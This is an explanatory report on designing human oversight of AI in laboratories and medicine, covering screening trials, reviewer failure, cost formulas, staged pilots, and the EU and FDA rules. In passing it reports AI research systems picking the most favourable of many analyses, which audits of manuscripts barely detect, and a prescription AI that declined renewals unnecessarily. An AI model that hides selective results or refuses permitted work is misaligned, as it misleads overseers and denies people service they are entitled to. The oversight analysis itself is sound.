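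The strongest medical evidence in favour of combining people and AI comes from Swedish breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

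Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same. According to Sánchez, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial shows that radiologists can detect more cancers with less reading when software directs their attention well, but it didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

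*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) also reports a favourable result. Reviewers checked whether court cases met a list of legal requirements, with an AI recommendation for each one. They followed some bad recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they were generally more accurate than either the AI alone or unaided people. Vaccaro and colleagues' earlier results would lead us to expect the combination to do worse than the AI alone, because the AI was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement.

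By contrast, access to GPT-4 barely helped 50 physicians diagnose complicated written cases. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is old, but the gap is still interesting because the physicians had access to better answers but barely benefited from them.

Sánchez's explanation is that people benefit when they can check the AI's output easily. A radiologist can look at the area the software has marked, but a physician who receives a fluent diagnosis has to repeat most of the reasoning to know whether to believe it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it also fits the court result, since a reviewer can compare one narrow requirement with the documents. A chemist can quickly check whether a recipe includes a banned solvent, but checking why a compound works might take a month.

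### Scientists checking research

Experiments with scientists as the reviewers are much rarer. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), 288 researchers in 103 teams checked whether they could reproduce published social science results. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some gave ChatGPT only minimal guidance while it did the checking.

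Teams without AI reproduced results as well as AI-assisted teams did. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), an earlier summary of the experiment, reports that the human-only teams' success rate was 57 percentage points higher than that of the AI-led teams. Current models are far more capable, so the gap would probably be much smaller now. The experiment still shows that researchers could check reproducibility well when they had time to work through the data and code themselves.

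A more recent paper, *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), tested approval gates. Two of its three researchers built HLER, the economics system with one gate for choosing a question and another for approving the paper. The newer version of HLER adds a gate where a person reviews the method. At that gate, a labour economist might have objected to the study of rural women's schooling. The experiment compared 100 runs of the newer version with 100 runs of a version without gates, using the same language model, and three experts judged the results.

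Critical failures occurred in 16% of the runs with gates and 72% of those without. The difference was largest for a set of population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where the rates were 16% and 88%. The model's training data probably contained little about these registers.

The version with gates also used fixed software to prepare the data and run the statistics, while in the other version the language model wrote its own code for both. The main comparison therefore can't separate the effects of the gates from those of the fixed software, though a further 80 runs suggested that each helped. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long the people at the gates spent on each decision or how closely they read the material.

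The experts found the method unconvincing in 35% of the runs with gates, even though a person had reviewed it. The rate was 69% without gates, so the system helped considerably. Still, the 84% of runs that were not counted as failures included some unsound studies.

Scientists who see only the finished paper have an even harder time catching errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, cites controlled trials in which peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in manuscripts, and training the reviewers helped little.

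Some errors leave almost no trace in a paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two AI research systems for four flaws, including picking the most favorable result after seeing them all. If a system tries twenty analyses and reports only the best, its paper may look exactly like one from a system that ran a single analysis and got lucky.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) found that audits for such flaws were 53.7% accurate when they used only the manuscript. The sample was balanced, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Accuracy rose to 81.5% with the records of what the system had done. Supervision of any kind depends on the people responsible for the system still being able to see what it does.

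### More results than anyone can read

Even an excellent reviewer can't catch errors in results they don't check. Suppose the chemistry group's system produces 200 results a day and a chemist needs 15 minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 50 hours. One reviewer working an eight-hour day can check 32, leaving 168 (84%) unchecked.

Suppose also that 10 of the 200 results are wrong and the reviewer chooses at random which ones to read. On average, they will read 1.6 of the wrong ones. If they spot a third of the errors they see, as the better groups of peer reviewers do, they will catch about one error every two days, out of the 20 the system produces in that time.

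The effect depends on the design. If results need approval, 840 will be waiting by the end of a five-day week, which is more than five weeks' work. The group could accept the delay, hire six more reviewers, or have the reviewer spend only 2.4 minutes on each result. The last could most easily happen without anyone deciding on it, and the approval records would look the same. If the reviewer is on the loop, no queue forms, and 168 results a day go ahead unread.

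*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach, 2026) describes a pilot that ran into this limit. Research teams tried to write empirical papers with several AI tools, which produced material faster than the teams could evaluate it together. Team members also worked with the AI in private sessions, so they had trouble understanding what their colleagues had done. The pilot was small and run under deadline pressure, but it suggests that adding reviewers may help less than the arithmetic implies if each reviewer knows only part of the project.

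Literature searches have the same bottleneck on a smaller scale. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) points out that an AI tool can produce 10 to 50 references in ten minutes, but somebody still has to read them. A researcher who cites them unread saves time by skipping the check.

### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on skills their supervisors had gained by controlling the process by hand, which the next generation would never have done. Some direct evidence now exists on whether AI causes skills to fade, mostly from doctors performing colonoscopies, in which they search the bowel for growths that could become cancer.

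Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of those they did without it. Sánchez treats this as an early warning, because the doctors weren't assigned to the two periods at random and the patients may have differed.

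A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but they kept almost none of the gain after they stopped using it, once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors.

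The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss, and the trial wouldn't have detected a loss confined to growths smaller than 5 millimetres. The Polish doctors also kept using AI in other procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped. Yuichi Mori, who co-authored both studies, says in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that more research is needed to confirm the effect.

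Failing to learn a skill may be a bigger risk for science than losing one. Scientific American also describes a trial in which Anthropic researchers gave 52 software engineers an unfamiliar coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted engineers averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill reviewers need. The trial covered a single task, so it can't show whether the assisted engineers would have caught up with practice.

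The sociologists da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to laboratories in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*. They worry most about young researchers in self-driving laboratories. Experienced chemists learned through manual work how a pipette feels when something is wrong and which instruments are unreliable. Researchers who start their careers working beside a robot may never learn this, so they may not know when to distrust its results. Overreliance then introduces errors that researchers no longer have the skill to recognise.

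Da Silva and colleagues' argument about skill loss is plausible, but they offer no measurements of it in laboratories. Their case studies are also weak evidence. They present the A-Lab as a warning, then praise the validation of new compounds in a paper with the same title and lead authors as the A-Lab paper. The critique of the A-Lab supports their view better, because it depended on chemists who had learned to read X-ray patterns without the A-Lab's software.

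It's also unclear which skills are worth keeping. Few chemists today could blow their own glassware, and their research doesn't suffer. Losing the ability to weigh powders accurately by hand may not matter much if a balance can verify the robot's work. The loss of a skill is more serious when no other check exists, as with judging whether an odd peak is an impurity or a discovery.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

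Several reviewers can make up for one another's lapses only if they miss different things. Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, and Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, fear that AI will make scientists' mistakes more alike. In Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett compares science that relies on a few AI models to a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient but can be destroyed by one disease. Similarly, an error in a widely used model could spread through many laboratories at once.

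Relying on the same model would weaken the usual safeguard of having another group check a result. If a chemistry group uses a model that misreads a certain kind of spectrum, and a rival group repeats the experiment and analyses it with the same model, their results will agree. Each group would reasonably take the agreement as confirmation.

AI reviewers already show this problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges whose mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. A standard formula for judges whose errors are correlated shows why adding more of them wouldn't help:

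effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are worth two independent ones when r is about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.3.

Human reviewers share errors too, because they often have the same training and read the same papers. But a chemist, a statistician and a toxicologist tend to overlook different things. Crockett and Messeri argue that varied perspectives make false assumptions easier to spot. That advantage shrinks if all three ask the same AI model to summarise the result before judging it.

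A shared blind spot can also be impossible to detect from any single result. Crockett and Messeri warn that scientists may drift towards questions that AI is good at answering and mistake those for all the questions worth asking. The 26 models in Bao and colleagues' survey almost never produced a hypothesis that an expected effect would be absent, even where the human authors had. A reviewer could find nothing wrong with any hypothesis on such a list and not notice that hypotheses of this kind were missing.

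## How is a design chosen and tested for a given decision?

Human reviewers miss many errors and block some good decisions, so an approval gate can do more harm than good. A laboratory therefore has to decide where review is worthwhile, and then test whether its own reviewers do it well.

### The probability and severity of harm

PDPC, whose framework defines the three designs, also offers a matrix to help organisations choose between them. The organisation estimates how likely a wrong decision is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. The chemistry group's decisions might fit the matrix like this:

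| | Harm is unlikely | Harm is likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe harm | Scaling up a well-understood reaction that gives off heat | Heating an untested mixture that could explode |
| Minor harm | Reordering a common solvent | Making a speculative compound that will probably fail |

PDPC doesn't assign a design to each box of the matrix and works through only one example, an online shop that recommends food to its customers. The recommendations may often be poor, but customers decide for themselves what to buy, so the harm is slight and PDPC sees no need for a person to intervene. The shop should still review its choice of design regularly.

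Requiring a chemist to approve each run is an easy choice for an untested mixture. The choice is harder for a well-understood reaction, because the chemist will approve hundreds of safe runs before a dangerous one comes up, and may no longer be checking closely by then. In that case, an automatic cooling system may protect the laboratory better than another approval step.

Besides reversibility and redress, PDPC considers whether the harm is physical or intangible, and whether a person can usefully take part. Nobody could approve each trade in high-speed finance, for example. A short deadline rules out human approval but doesn't make the decision safer, as with the overheating reaction that the robot has two seconds to cool.

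### Approval checkpoints for AI agents

The matrix suits a system that repeatedly makes one kind of decision. An AI agent may take dozens of different actions in one task, from reading a file to placing an order, and each could belong in a different box of the matrix. Singapore launched a separate guide for agents on 22 January 2026, according to the ministry announcement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), and revised it in May.

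The guide, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), comes from the agency that also acts as PDPC. It recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
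- limits that users set for themselves, such as a maximum price for purchases

The third is especially useful in a laboratory because nobody has to foresee the particular danger. If the chemistry group's agent ordered ten times the usual amount of a reagent, the order would wait for a chemist even though no rule mentioned that reagent.

IMDA also says that approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. A reviewer may need to edit a complicated plan before approving it, and a high-risk action may warrant a written reason. Keeping requests short is in some tension with PDPC's demand for enough information to make a real decision, because a one-line request, though easy to read, may leave out the detail that would have made a chemist object.

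One of IMDA's case studies is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lapses at the end of the session. Approval to run a typed command can last for the whole project. Monitoring software can require fresh approval if a later command looks suspicious, but otherwise the engineer is out of the loop after the first approval. A laboratory that copies this arrangement has to decide how long each approval lasts, because a chemist who allows a robot to use a solvent in one reaction may not want it used in the next fifty.

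IMDA recommends denying an action by default if the approver is unreachable or no approval policy covers it. This default works well when an agent asks to start a reaction, but a reaction that is already running needs a safe shutdown instead.

### When review pays

The matrix can't settle whether a particular review is worth its cost. Suppose the chemistry group's system orders large batches of promising compounds from a manufacturer, and the group is wondering whether a chemist should approve each order. On average, review pays when

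p × d × C − (1 − p) × f × V > r

Here p is the chance that an order is wrong, d is the share of wrong orders that the chemist catches, and C is the cost of a wrong order that goes ahead. The chemist also blocks a share f of the good orders, and each good order blocked loses a value V. The review itself costs r. The first term is the loss that review prevents, and the second is the loss that it causes.

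Suppose each error would cost $20,000 and the chemist catches 60% of them. The chemist also blocks 5% of good orders, losing $2,000 each time, and each review costs $150 in the chemist's time.

| | 5% of orders are wrong | 0.5% of orders are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss prevented | 0.05 × 0.60 × $20,000 = $600 | 0.005 × 0.60 × $20,000 = $60 |
| Loss from blocking good orders | 0.95 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $95 | 0.995 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $99.50 |
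| Benefit before the chemist's time | $505 | −$39.50 |
| Cost of the chemist's time | $150 | $150 |
| Does review pay? | Yes | No |

At the lower error rate, the group would lose money even if the chemist worked for free, because blocking good orders would lose more than catching bad ones would save. The break-even error rate is about 2.1%.

The result also depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. When 5% of orders are wrong, review is worthwhile only if the chemist catches at least 24.5% of the errors. Peer reviewers who find a quarter to a third of planted errors would barely meet that threshold.

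*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies a simpler version of this rule to an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that checked figures from company accounts. It could look up one line of a financial statement at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking every line took 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 minutes out of 600).

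A partial check, such as one lookup on the riskiest line, may be worthwhile when errors are too rare to justify a full check. The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a full check takes 27 minutes per draft and saves an average of 12, while a single lookup takes three and saves nearly four. The 32% comes from only 25 faulty drafts, so the exact saving is uncertain.

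### Where averages mislead

An average can hide a rare but very large loss. If 999 out of 1,000 errors cost $10,000 each and the other costs $10 million, the average is still about $20,000, so the formula gives the same answer as before. But the large loss could close the laboratory, and the 60% of errors that the chemist catches may all be ordinary ones. When a mistake could kill someone, the group should first decide what chance of a death it will accept, and use the formula only to choose between designs that meet that limit.

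The group may also not know p. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 2.1% break-even point, it would have to check about 145 orders thoroughly and find nothing wrong. For a limit of one disaster in 10,000 decisions, it would need about 30,000 decisions without a disaster. The group should restart the count whenever it installs a new model or moves to unfamiliar chemistry, because the old record describes a different system or task.

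### Four decisions in one drug project

The enzyme project now has a promising compound. The group's AI system could make four decisions on the way to a clinical trial, and a sensible design for each would look something like this.

| Decision | If it goes wrong | Starting design | What would tighten it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking the literature | Someone misses a useful paper | Out of the loop, with spot checks | The search is looking for known dangers |
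| Ordering a routine assay | The group wastes $200 and a day | On the loop, with a spending limit | The assay would use up a scarce sample |
| Starting an animal study | Animals suffer and months of work are lost | In the loop | Reviewers disagree, or the compound is unlike any tested before |
| Dosing a first patient | A person may be injured or die | In the loop, with several specialists | Any unexplained result in the animal study |

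By the formula, approval is not worthwhile for the routine assay. If a mistake costs $200 and the chemist catches 60% of mistakes, review would save only $120 per order even if every order were wrong, which is less than the $150 each review costs. The answer changes if the assay would consume the last of a tumour sample, because the loss is then far more than $200.

For the animal study, the formula can give only a lower limit on the value of review, because it counts the money lost in a failed study but not the animals' suffering. If review is worth its cost on money alone, the suffering strengthens the case for it. If it isn't, the group may still want review because of the suffering.

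The first dose in a trial involves at least two decisions. Specialists must approve the dose beforehand, and they can take days to do so. After it is given, someone must watch the patient and be able to stop further dosing. An approval gate covers only the first decision, and the patient could still react badly an hour after the dose, so the trial also needs supervision and stopping rules.

A mistake that is harmless early in the project can also become dangerous in a later decision. If the literature ranking puts a report of liver damage from a similar compound near the bottom, the specialists approving the first dose may never see it. Somebody should therefore repeat the search for known dangers, using a different method, before the animal study and again before the first dose.

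### Sending only some cases to people

When some decisions are much riskier than others, reviewing only the riskier ones can save more money than reviewing all or none. Suppose 2% of the group's next 1,000 batch orders are wrong, which is just below the rate at which review breaks even. Reviewing all 1,000 would lose about $8,000. But if 100 of the orders involve unfamiliar chemistry and have a 15.5% error rate, while the other 900 have a rate of 0.5%, reviewing only the 100 would gain about $163,000.

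The gain depends on how well the group can tell the risky orders from the safe ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an evaluation called READY, in which the accuracy of two systems working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, about a quarter less. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have missed this difference in the reviewers' workload.

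The SciPredict results suggest that a model's stated confidence may be a poor way to choose cases. Other signals may work better, such as a wide uncertainty range from a Gaussian process, disagreement between two models, or a recipe unlike any in the laboratory's records.

People who supervise AI sometimes work out similar rules by themselves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Participants thought the AI was more likely to err on unusual answers and on tests given no points or full points, so they prioritized those. They also looked for students who had failed because the AI gave too few points. Review can be worthwhile because p is high, as with the unusual answers, or because C is high, as with the wrongly failed students.

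A system can also be too cautious. Since early 2026, Utah has let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and that physicians considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious. About 9% of all cases therefore went to a doctor unnecessarily. A less cautious setting would reduce that number but would probably let more unsafe renewals through. When the system recommended renewal, physicians agreed 91% of the time. These figures come from a small sample that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed, and the state has started an independent review.

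The group should also check a random sample of the cases it does not select, whatever selection method it uses. The collider experiments do this with crossings that their trigger would normally discard.

### Loosening oversight in stages

A group that doesn't know an AI system's error rate can start by having a person approve every decision, then relax the design as evidence builds up. Utah's acne pilot, which began in October 2026, does this with an AI system from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't cover severe acne.

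| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Design for each prescription |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The first 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it | In the loop |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Review every prescription after the AI issues it | Out of the loop, with full review later |
| 3 | The rest | Review a sample | Out of the loop, with spot checks |

Accounts of the third stage differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly reviews of a sample, while ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes monthly reviews of a 10% sample, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. ABC News also reports that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage.

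According to ABC News, the first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, and moving on also requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Nolla Health can't relax the plan by itself, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow its safety protocol and all parties to sign any change.

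These targets are reasonable for acne creams but would be too weak for a more dangerous treatment. If none of the first 100 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3%. The agreement figure is hard to interpret, because a physician who reads the AI's prescription before deciding may agree too readily. It also counts a minor disagreement over the strength of a cream the same as a missed skin cancer.

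The earlier refill pilot also had stages. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and retrospective review for the next 1,000. But Utah's medical licensing board learned about the pilot only after it had started, and called for its immediate suspension in April 2026. State officials defended their vetting and set up a joint working group with the board. Nolla Health consulted the board before launching its acne service. That order seems better, because doctors are more likely than a software company to spot a badly placed checkpoint.

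The chemistry group could use the same stages for its robot's recipes, but it should expect spot checks to find problems slowly. Suppose the robot makes 200 recipes a week and 1% contain a serious mistake. If chemists check a tenth of the recipes, they will see one mistake every five weeks on average, by which time the robot will have made ten. If they recognise only 60% of the mistakes they see, they will take more than eight weeks on average to find the first. A 10% sample is therefore a poor safeguard against any mistake that the laboratory must not repeat.

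### Planting errors

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A laboratory can test all three before a real failure occurs.

The most direct test is to slip known errors into the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests something similar in *Human review*, with "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. In the chemistry group, software would have to remove each planted order after the chemist's decision, so that a mistaken approval couldn't send it to the manufacturer.

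The test doesn't have to be large. If the chemist catches 18 of 30 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 42% and 75%. That is enough to show that review is worthwhile when 5% of orders are wrong, because the chemist then needs to catch only 24.5% of the errors. The queue should also include orders that the group knows are good, because the group estimates f in the formula from how many of those the chemist blocks.

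*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used the same method to test AI reviewers, which a laboratory might want to use alongside its chemists. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A laboratory should therefore plant omissions too, for example by deleting the step that stops the reaction from a recipe.

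Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which could reverse the advantage of using several reviewers. Suppose five AI tools together catch 93% of the group's wrong orders, but each flags a different random 5% of the good ones. About 23% of good orders would get at least one flag. If 5% of orders are wrong and the group blocks everything that any tool flags, the benefit would be about $500 per order before the cost of the tools. The best tool alone, catching 71% of wrong orders and flagging 5% of good ones, would give $615. Having a chemist check the flags before blocking anything would recover some of the loss.

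Planted errors should appear in the process as well as the results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. The group could alter a log to show that the robot used the wrong bottle, leave the final report looking normal, and see whether anyone notices.

### Override rates and later defects

IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything, and fast responses may indicate automation bias or fatigue. These figures are easy to collect because the software already has them.

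Override rates are also easy to misread. When 5% of batch orders are wrong, the chemist in the worked example rejects 7.75% of all orders (3% that are wrong and 4.75% that are good). Someone who rejected one order in 13 at random would have almost the same override rate but catch only 8% of the errors. A sudden change in the rate is worth investigating, but the rate alone can't show whether the chemist is rejecting the right orders.

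Planted errors also have a weakness, because reviewers may look harder when they suspect a test. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most oversight experiments use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, which leaves a gap between the research and overseers' actual work. Laboratories can partly close this gap by following up on real decisions.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record each defect found in AI-generated work, how severe it is, how long it took to discover, and whether a person had reviewed the work. The chemistry group could do the same with its orders. If it chooses orders for review at random and the reviewed ones have as many defects as the others, the review isn't reducing defects. The comparison doesn't work if the group sends only difficult orders for review, because those would have more defects anyway.

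### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A test can measure automation bias directly by having reviewers write down their own judgment, look at the AI's answer, and then make a final decision. The record shows how often each reviewer changed a right answer to a wrong one, and how often the AI's answer corrected a mistake.

The procedure may also reduce the bias. When the British breast-screening readers could see the AI's prompts, they overlooked more of the cancers the AI had missed. A reader who had marked a suspicious area before the prompts appeared would at least have to decide to ignore that area.

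It takes more time, however. Most participants in the grading workshops began by grading the tests themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* regards this as doing the AI's job instead of overseeing it. Grading everything twice also loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save. The workshops show that people readily work this way, but not that it helps them catch more errors. The group could reserve the procedure for the animal study and the first dose, and use it on a small random sample of everything else.

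### Intervention drills

A supervisor who notices a problem still has to stop it in time. In a drill, the group could run the robot with coloured water, switch off the cooling without warning, and measure how long the person on call takes to bring the equipment to a safe state. If the real reaction would become dangerous after ten minutes and the drill takes twelve, the stop button does not protect against a cooling failure. In another drill, the group could make the approver unreachable to check that new actions wait and running ones shut down safely.

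Laboratories have published little evidence of how well such interventions work. Nobody used the stop controls during the Toronto dye campaign, for example. The A-Lab's error handling worked far better for powder recovery than for its box furnaces, which suggests a laboratory should test each piece of equipment separately. Drills also cover only the failures somebody thought to rehearse.

### Results that should tighten the design

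The group should agree on its response to bad results before running any tests, because its members will be tempted to explain away a failure once the robot is producing useful data.

| Result | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Reviewers catch too few errors for review to pay | Give them better evidence or choose reviewers with other expertise; if that fails, rely on a verifier or fixed limits |
| A reviewer approves a planted error that could hurt someone | Pause decisions of that kind, then require a second specialist |
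| Reviewers often abandon right answers after seeing the AI's | Have them record their own judgment first |
| Spot checks find errors in cases that nobody reviewed | Send more cases to people, or choose them by a different signal |
| A drill takes longer than the process allows | Install an automatic safe stop, or don't run the process unattended |
| A serious error gets through | Return to approval of every decision until the group understands the cause |

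If a chemist misses errors because forty orders arrive every morning, the group would do better to send the chemist only the ten riskiest and set a price limit that stops the rest from doing much damage. Requiring more approvals, say sixty a morning, would probably lower the catch rate further.

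## What do the rules require, and who answers for the result?

The rules place duties on people and organisations, because an AI system can't be fined or dismissed. The European Union's AI Act, unlike Singapore's frameworks, sets binding rules for how people should oversee some AI systems. But it doesn't cover much of laboratory science, where older rules on medicines, microbes, animals and volunteers matter more.

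### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the Act covers systems classed as high-risk, such as AI in many medical devices or in hiring. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as of July 2026, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

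- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A button that cut the power to a reactor's cooling pump would not meet the last requirement. All five requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a riskier or more autonomous system needs stronger measures.

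Article 14 doesn't generally require an approval gate, so an on-the-loop design could be acceptable if the supervisor understands the system and can override and stop it. The exception is software that identifies people remotely from features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows some exemptions for policing and border control. A design that nobody can override would be very hard to reconcile with the article.

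The requirement on automation bias is fairly weak. Overseers must be able to stay aware of the bias, but the article sets no minimum for how many errors they catch, and a radiologist who knows about automation bias may still follow a wrong suggestion. The requirement that oversight be effective is more promising, because a provider could support a claim of effectiveness by planting errors and reporting how many the overseers found.

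None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment and education must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028.

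The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the heavier than expected burden of compliance to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. It also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection, so the eventual duties for a medical device could differ from the list above.

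### Where the research exclusion ends

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development" (quoted from AGORA, a collection of AI laws). According to a recital, lawmakers wanted to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research. Research aimed at a product is also exempt until someone puts the system on the market or into service.

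The chemistry group's ranking software could move through several of these categories.

| What happens to the software | Position under the Act |
| --- | --- |
| The group builds it only to rank compounds in its own research | Excluded |
| The group uses a general-purpose language model for the same job | Probably not excluded, because the developer didn't make the model only for science |
| The group develops a version to help hospitals choose antibiotics | Outside the Act during development, except for testing in real-world conditions |
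| Hospitals use that version to treat patients | Covered, and high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it |

Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI* explains that the research exemption in the third row doesn't cover real-world testing, which has its own article in the Act. A group that tries its software on real patients can't avoid the rules by calling the work research.

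A system that falls outside the exclusion isn't automatically high-risk. Cuatrecasas lists the eight areas in which stand-alone systems can be high-risk, which include biometrics, education and law enforcement but not laboratory research. A system can also be high-risk through its connection to a regulated product, but the 2026 amendment narrowed this route by redefining "safety component". Software that only helps a robot arm work faster has no safety function, unlike software that stops the arm when a hand gets in its way.

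In *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), Simmons & Simmons expects most uses of AI in developing and making medicines to fall outside the high-risk requirements too. The compound the group discovers must still satisfy medicines law, whatever software found it.

Adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Cuatrecasas says the guidelines base classification on the system's intended purpose and treat human oversight as one of the conditions for compliance.

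### How the FDA judges an AI model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a drug. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out a framework for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It explicitly excludes drug discovery, so the chemistry group could use AI to choose its enzyme, rank 5,000 compounds and pick a winner without having to follow the framework. If the group later used a model to argue that a dose was safe for volunteers, the framework would apply.

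The framework concerns a model's credibility, meaning trust, based on evidence, in how the model performs in one particular role. A company goes through seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the model's role, including what other evidence will be used.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
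7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the role.

The third step combines model influence, which is how much the model's evidence counts relative to the other evidence, with decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong answer would be. The FDA works through two hypothetical examples.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying 24 hours in hospital? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
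| Other evidence | None, so the model alone decides | Staff measure a sample from every batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High, because a participant could have a life-threatening reaction at home | High, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

Higher risk calls for stricter performance targets and more detailed documentation. The company making Drug B lowers the risk by measuring some vials independently. By the same reasoning, human involvement is better judged by how much it lowers the risk than by the number of approval steps. A reviewer who looked only at the model's output and pressed "approve" would barely lower the risk, because the approval would add no new evidence. A physician who examined each Drug A participant before deciding would lower it much more.

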